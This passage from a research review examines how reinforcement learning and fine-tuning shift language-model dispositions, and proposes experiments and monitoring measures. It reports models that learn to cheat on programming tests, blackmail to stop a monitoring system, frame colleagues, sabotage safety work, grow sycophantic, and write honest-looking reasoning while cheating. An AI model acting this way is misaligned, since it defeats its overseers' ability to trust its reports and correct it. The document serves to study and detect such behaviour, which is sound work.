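The mathematics run used more than six times as many samples and changed the student's behaviour much less. With another model, Qwen3-14B, removing the student's misaligned answers before each update did not reduce the effect, so the training did more than amplify openly misaligned ones.

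Other studies let models learn to cheat on programming tasks during RL. The results range from broad misalignment, in work at Anthropic, to the milder outcome reported in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*.

### Restoring the old behaviour

A small update can also reverse the misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 insecure answers and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its rate of misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1%. Training it instead on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original training, lowered the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

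The recovery was less complete on a wider set of tests, where some behaviours improved much more slowly and had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Brief retraining on an unrelated subject seems to have removed the broadly malicious behaviour but left more of the tendency to write insecure code.

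Askin and colleagues similarly found that good examples from almost any combination of subject and task brought misalignment close to zero, regardless of which combination had caused it.

The smallest reported numbers of examples needed for a misaligned model to recover may be misleading. Rao and colleagues first found that a model recovered after only 40 examples of safe financial advice, and that further training on risky advice then failed to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the team made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again.

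Quick recovery would be stronger evidence that the old character survived misalignment if recovery clearly took less training than misalignment did. The OpenAI experiment used 6,000 examples to misalign the model and about 140 to restore it, but 6,000 was the size of the dataset, not the minimum needed. Distillation offers a fairer comparison. Askin and colleagues found that good teachers restored misaligned students almost completely, while bad teachers passed on only part of their misalignment to good students. They think the students' extensive earlier safety training may explain this. If so, the character that was easy to recover came partly from post-training.

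### Large updates with little effect

More training doesn't necessarily mean more change. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights. They left the data unchanged for one version, removed most discussion of AI for another, added stories about badly behaved AI systems for a third, and added stories about well-behaved ones for the fourth. The added stories made up about 1% of the data. All four models then received the same post-training.

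The team measured misalignment with questions that offered a good and a bad course of action. They then fine-tuned the models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. The models' misalignment rates stayed about the same.

The content of the training mattered far more than its amount. The same four models all became misaligned after fine-tuning on small sets of bad medical, financial or sports advice. If those sets were about as large as the one in the table above, they contained at most a sixtieth as many tokens as the harmless fine-tuning.

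Timing also mattered. Adding 500 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI at the very end of base training worked almost as well as adding ten times as many throughout training. After post-training, the model that got the stories at the end chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that got them throughout.

### What a low ratio can still show

These experiments refute the claim that a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour only slightly. They do not refute the weaker claim that the model still plays one of the characters it learned in pretraining. On this view, training on insecure code made the model play a villain it had learned in pretraining rather than creating a new one.

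Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence for the weaker claim. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's internal activity while the model processed pretraining text. This tool breaks a network's activity into many separate directions, and one of the 2.1 million directions was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" direction in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. Strengthening it also lowered the original model's loss on all the bad-advice data before any fine-tuning. Playing a bad character was therefore an easy way to fit the examples, as the persona selection model would predict.

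However, the method's directions came from pretraining text, so it would tend to describe even a new character as a combination of old ones. Comparisons of behaviour give weaker support. Zhang and colleagues scored misaligned models and their pretrained versions on the same questions and found an average correlation of about 0.3. A correlation of that size explains only about 9% of the variation, so the misaligned models had not simply gone back to behaving like the pretrained ones.

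### An experiment that could settle it

To separate the two possibilities, researchers would have to vary the characters in the pretraining data and then apply the same small update. The four models from Tice and colleagues come closest to this test. The version with little AI discussion in its data became misaligned like the others, so stories about evil AI are probably not necessary for misalignment. But its data still contained plenty of human villains. After training on bad medical advice, it produced the claim that men should hold most decision-making power, which it could easily have learned from human writing.

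Askin and colleagues had more control because they pretrained a small model on artificial data. Each problem had two possible answers, and they arbitrarily labelled one "misaligned". Raising that answer's share of pretraining from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled the spread of misalignment on the hardest task, from about 7% to 15%, but made little difference on the easiest. Pretraining therefore affected the spread, but the most important comparison would be with a model that had never seen the misaligned answer.

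A cleaner experiment could use an invented type of character:

1. Pretrain two copies of a model on the same human text, plus stories about people who give wrong unit conversions. In copy A's stories these people flatter everyone they meet, and in copy B's they are rude.
2. Give both copies the same brief RL, with a reward only for wrong unit conversions.
3. Test both for flattery and rudeness in unrelated conversations.
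4. Repeat with 10 and 100 times as much RL.

If a small amount of RL selects a character from pretraining, copy A should become more flattering and copy B ruder, even though the reward favours neither trait. If RL creates a new character, both copies should change in the same way. A difference that appears after brief RL and fades after longer RL would show roughly when the model stops relying on the characters it learned in pretraining. Researchers could then check whether this happens at a consistent amount of compute, number of steps or KL divergence across tasks.

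## Which measures track dispositions during reinforcement learning

Most of the experiments on small updates used supervised fine-tuning. To find out whether any measure of RL predicts a change in character, researchers have to record the measure and test the model's dispositions in the same RL runs. Few studies have done both, and in those, the behaviour that earned reward and the way the prompt presented the task affected dispositions much more than the amount of RL did.

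### When cheating spreads

Anthropic's cheating experiment comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025). The team told models about ways to cheat, either in the prompt or in synthetic documents added to their training data, then trained them by RL on programming tasks where those tricks worked. The models learned to cheat. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., 2026) reports that the models began to misbehave in other ways at about the same point in training, such as by trying to sabotage safety work. The broader misbehaviour did not appear when the prompt presented cheating as acceptable.

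The amount of RL was similar with and without a prompt that permits cheating, but the match is imperfect because the prompt also changes what the model writes during training and can make it start cheating sooner.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in runs of only 24 steps. They took 103 programming problems, made the tests incorrect and left loopholes, such as letting the program exit before any test ran. They scored misalignment on ten measures. One tested whether the model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system, and another whether it would frame a colleague to expand its own role. Models that learned to cheat without a special instruction scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models whose prompt described cheating as aligned behaviour also learned to cheat, but scored about the same as models that had never learned to.

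Jose and Stastny also kept the RL the same but first trained Llama on about 200 million tokens of synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to speak well of cheating, even under hostile questioning. After RL it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than any run without the documents, although runs with and without them ended up cheating on nearly every problem. The documents had already raised the score on the blackmail test before RL, but the difference between the two groups remained when the team left that test out.

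Most of the document-trained models were cheating after 10 to 15 steps. From then on, nearly every rollout in a group earned the same reward, so the advantages were close to zero and the models almost stopped changing. Misalignment stayed flat for the rest of the run while steps, rollouts and FLOP kept rising.

However, the link between cheating and broader misalignment is not reliable. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's experiment with four open models. The models learned to cheat in most runs, but their misalignment varied a lot. In two runs that differed only in their random seeds, the same 7-billion-weight Olmo model framed the colleague in 65% and 39% of tests. In one setting, training made the largest model less misaligned. Prompts that permitted cheating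 had no clear benefit, and the runs with the highest rates on the blackmail and framing tests used such prompts.

Golechha and colleagues also ran the same RL with the loopholes closed. One of these control models drifted slightly towards misalignment without any cheating, so a comparison with the original model alone would have overstated how much of the change was due to cheating.

A second score that the model never receives can show when cheating starts. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), this score was the true reward, which stopped rising in two models when they began to cheat and fell in two others. It detects only the cheating, however. The runs with different prompts show that two models can cheat equally often and still differ in their other behavior.

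### Equal amounts of RL, different dispositions

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) ran a much cleaner comparison. They trained a model with 0.5 billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The runs differed in how often the hint was right. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 questions per update and 8 answers per question, for 12,800 rollouts.

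The team then tested for sycophancy by giving the model wrong hints and checking whether its answer changed when the hint did.

| Hints that were right during training | Effect of a wrong hint after training |
|---|---|
| No hints | near zero |
| 10% | near zero |
| 25% | near zero |
| 50% | the model follows almost every hint |
| 75% | the model follows almost every hint |
| 90% | the model follows almost every hint |

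With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, but a model that is bad at arithmetic benefits from following one that is right half the time. The reward rule did not take hints into account, but following them was correlated with success in some runs. The number of rollouts, the number of steps and the reward rule were the same in every run, so none of them could have predicted which models would become sycophantic.

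OpenAI found a similar result at a much larger scale. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models with the same amount of RL compute on data that was 95% the same. For the remaining 5%, one model received ordinary RL data and the other received conversations in which a grader rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The second model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

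Training with the original reward significantly improved the model on seven of ten representative tests. A control run that used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness brought no significant improvement on any of the ten, which shows that the improvements came from the reward. In another run, all the added conversations were about health, yet the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including one that measured cheating on impossible programming tasks.

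Some of the improvement may reflect caution, since the model refused 23.9% of the requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. But even among questions that both models answered, it scored higher on 19 of 20 tests. Part of the improvement could also come from the model recognizing that it was being tested. On 16 tests built from real user traffic, where this is less likely, the average gain was 3.6 points.

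Even a single run can affect two dispositions differently. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution that contained rules about harm and honesty and two arbitrary preferences, one for certain cheeses and one for America. They then applied RL that rewarded breaking some of the rules. The preference for America often faded, while the preference for cheeses mostly survived. The number of steps and the change in the weights were the same for both preferences, so no single figure for the run could have predicted both results.

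Training history also affected how quickly the behaviour changed. In one experiment, the reward favoured answering harmful requests if they looked like mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%, while the models with character training did so for 60%. By 120 steps the rates were about the same, but their justifications still differed. The character-trained models argued that their rules didn't apply before 92% of their harmful answers, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model. On a separate honesty test, lying increased in the original model but barely changed in the character-trained ones.

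Dispositions also correlate only weakly with one another, which makes it hard for any single measure to track them all. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a wide range of alignment tests. The average rank correlation between two tests was only about 0.11, so a model's honesty, for example, may be a poor predictor of whether it cheats.

### KL divergence and safety

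*RL's Razor* linked KL divergence to the loss of old skills, but the evidence on dispositions is thinner and mixed. *Safety Instincts* (2025) used RL to make models resist harmful prompts and varied the strength of the KL penalty. The model trained with the weakest penalty moved furthest from its starting point and resisted 99.7% of attacks, compared with 93.6% for the strongest penalty. The weakest penalty also lowered the model's score on a reasoning test by 5.6 points.

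*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) similarly found that, up to a limit, models that moved further in KL during safety training kept a higher safety score after later fine-tuning. In both cases, larger changes meant more safety because the reward favoured safety. A reward that favoured harm would presumably have reversed this relationship.

Golechha and colleagues varied the KL penalty in runs where the models learned to cheat. Among the runs they selected as most misaligned, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.0% with no penalty and 4.3% with the strongest penalty in that comparison. This is weak evidence because the team chose the runs and checkpoints by hand. They also noticed that a stronger penalty made the written reasoning less faithful, in that the model would reason about an honest solution and then cheat anyway. Using the penalty to protect a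 model's character might therefore make its cheating harder to spot.

A small KL, as noted earlier, limits how much any behaviour can change on the prompts tested. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* gives a simple form of this limit for any behaviour that a judge scores from 0 to 1:

change in average score ≤ √(KL / 2)

Here KL is in nats and covers the whole answer. To guarantee that no such behaviour changes by more than 5 percentage points, the KL must be at most 0.005 nats. For an answer of 5,000 tokens, that is one millionth of a nat per token, which any useful amount of RL would probably exceed. At 2 nats, the limit is 100 percentage points, so it no longer excludes any change. Even when the KL is small, the weights can change a lot in ways that hardly affect answers to the training prompts but may affect answers to other prompts.

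### Movement along a trait direction

Measuring only the size of a change doesn't show whether a model has become more or less honest. Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, are an attempt to measure direction as well. A persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) when it shows a trait and when it doesn't.

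Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, use a variant of this method with seven traits, including honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking. For each trait, it works like this:

1. They write five system prompts that express the trait and five that contradict it, and combine each with 30 questions.
2. They record the activations in one layer just before the model starts to answer, and average them separately for the 150 prompts of each kind.
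3. They subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. This is the trait direction.
4. At each later checkpoint, they run 115 neutral prompts and calculate how far the average activations have moved along that direction.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a model has only two activations and the honesty direction is (1, 0). One run moves the activations by (3, 4) and another by (−3, 4). Both runs move them a distance of 5, but the first moves them 3 units towards honesty and the second 3 units away from it.

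Nghiem and colleagues compared two fine-tuning runs of a Llama model that had moved equally far along the main axis of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. They could tell the runs apart using the full set of seven movements.

The team fitted a separate predictor for each of four models, using four training datasets, and tested it on three other datasets. Of 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous, meaning more than 6% of their answers were misaligned. The predictors missed about 4 of these and wrongly flagged about 5 of the 251 safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, the warning came by the time the model's answers crossed the 6% threshold.

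*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) offers independent support for persona vectors. Training examples that pushed a model's activations further along an "evil" direction led to more evil behaviour after fine-tuning. Text written in an evil character pushed the activations much further than incorrect advice did.

These are the most promising results for any measure, but they all come from supervised fine-tuning. The predictors also need data from earlier runs of the same model, including some that went wrong, and Nghiem and colleagues expect them to need recalibration when the training method changes, as it would with RL. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked activations through 13 checkpoints of an RL run. It found small, gradual changes, mostly in the later layers, and many of the strengthened features concerned formatting and the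 structure of the reasoning. These findings don't establish whether the model's character changed.

### Predicting which traits will spread

Soubki and colleagues approach the problem from the reward instead of the model's activations. They use the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. Let s be the amount of a trait in an answer, and let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Averages are over answers from the old model, and the average of ω is always 1. Then:

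change in the trait = average(ω × s) − average(s) = Cov(ω, s)

If 20% of a model's answers are sycophantic and an update makes each of those answers 1.5 times as likely, the covariance is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.1, so sycophancy rises by 10 percentage points, to 30%. The equation applies to any trait one can score from the prompt and answer, whether or not the reward concerns it.

In the experiment with hints, the sum of these covariances matched the measured change in sycophancy to within 0.033 in every condition. A close match is expected because the equation is an identity. Calculating ω requires the updated model, which one could instead test directly for sycophancy. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes and do not claim that it forecasts them.

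A forecast would have to use something measurable before the update, such as how strongly a trait correlates with reward. In a separate run on word problems, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally became stronger, and those that correlated negatively became weaker, but the initial correlation did not predict the size of the change. Most of the change happened within three to five steps, while the model's accuracy kept improving, which is another reason not to use gains in skill to judge how much else has changed.

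*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied how a judge model's traits pass to a student through the scores the judge gives. No quantity measured before training correctly ranked the nine conditions by the size of the transfer, and the best had a correlation of only 0.27. In one case, the alignment between the updates and the trait started near zero and grew during training. A model's answers change during RL, so a correlation measured at the start can soon be out of date.

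### The measures compared

The table lists the evidence for each measure. A blank cell means that none of these studies supplies the entry.

| Quantity | Study | Disposition measured | Result | Confounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Jagadeesh and colleagues | 53 tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour | Equal compute, but one model did better on 44 tests | More refusals; possible recognition of tests |
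| Rollouts and optimizer steps | Soubki and colleagues | Following wrong hints | Equal counts, but effects near zero or near total | One small model; a narrow trait |
| Optimizer steps | Khursheed and colleagues | Harmful answers to disguised requests | 82% or 60% after 60 steps, depending on earlier training | The reward targeted this behaviour |
| Tokens trained on | | | | |
| Bits of reward | | | | |
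| Weight change | | | | |
| KL penalty | *Safety Instincts* | Resisting harmful prompts | 99.7% with the weakest penalty, 93.6% with the strongest | The reward favoured safety; penalty strength is only a proxy for KL |
| KL penalty | Golechha and colleagues | Broad misalignment | 4.0% without a penalty, 4.3% with one | Hand-picked runs and checkpoints |
| Compute-equivalent gain | | | | |
| Rate of cheating | Jose and Stastny | Broad misalignment | Nearly equal rates, but different scores | Synthetic documents raised one score before RL |
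| Size of activation change | *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* | | | |
| Movement along trait directions | Nghiem and colleagues | Broad misalignment | Missed about 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints | Supervised fine-tuning only; needs calibration |
| Covariance of trait and update | Soubki and colleagues | Following wrong hints | Within 0.033 of the measured change | Requires the updated model |

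Compute and step count have had the fairest tests, and neither tracked dispositions. Nobody has tested the measures with blank rows, so they could still work. KL divergence has been only partly tested, because these studies varied the penalty but did not relate the measured divergence to dispositions run by run.

### The missing matched-run experiment

No study has yet compared all the candidate measures on the same RL runs. One could do so as follows:

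1. Choose an open model. Before any RL, fix the trait directions and a set of tests for dispositions such as lying, sycophancy and cheating when the model knows how.
2. Train copies on the same programming problems under three conditions: with loopholes, with loopholes and a prompt that permits using them, and without loopholes.
3. Within each condition, vary the learning rate, the KL penalty and the length of the run, so that some runs match in steps but differ in KL and others match in KL but differ in steps.
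4. At regular checkpoints, record every measure in the table and run all the tests.
5. Fit a prediction from each measure on some of the runs. Then check it on the others, on a new kind of task and on a second base model.

A measure would pass if models with the same reading had similar dispositions across all three conditions, and if it predicted the results on the new task better than assuming no change. The variation between random seeds in the UK experiment suggests using at least five seeds per setting. Three conditions, three KL penalties and five seeds would take 45 runs, before varying the learning rate. Jose and Stastny needed only 24 steps to produce broad misalignment, so a first version need not take much compute.

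Any conclusion about a ratio would also require a fourth condition, in which copies of the model continue pretraining on human text. Researchers could then check whether a given amount of KL or weight change goes with the same change in dispositions regardless of the kind of training. A few runs should continue for ten or a hundred times as many steps, with new problems to keep the advantages from falling to zero, because the pessimistic argument concerns much longer RL than any of these studies used.
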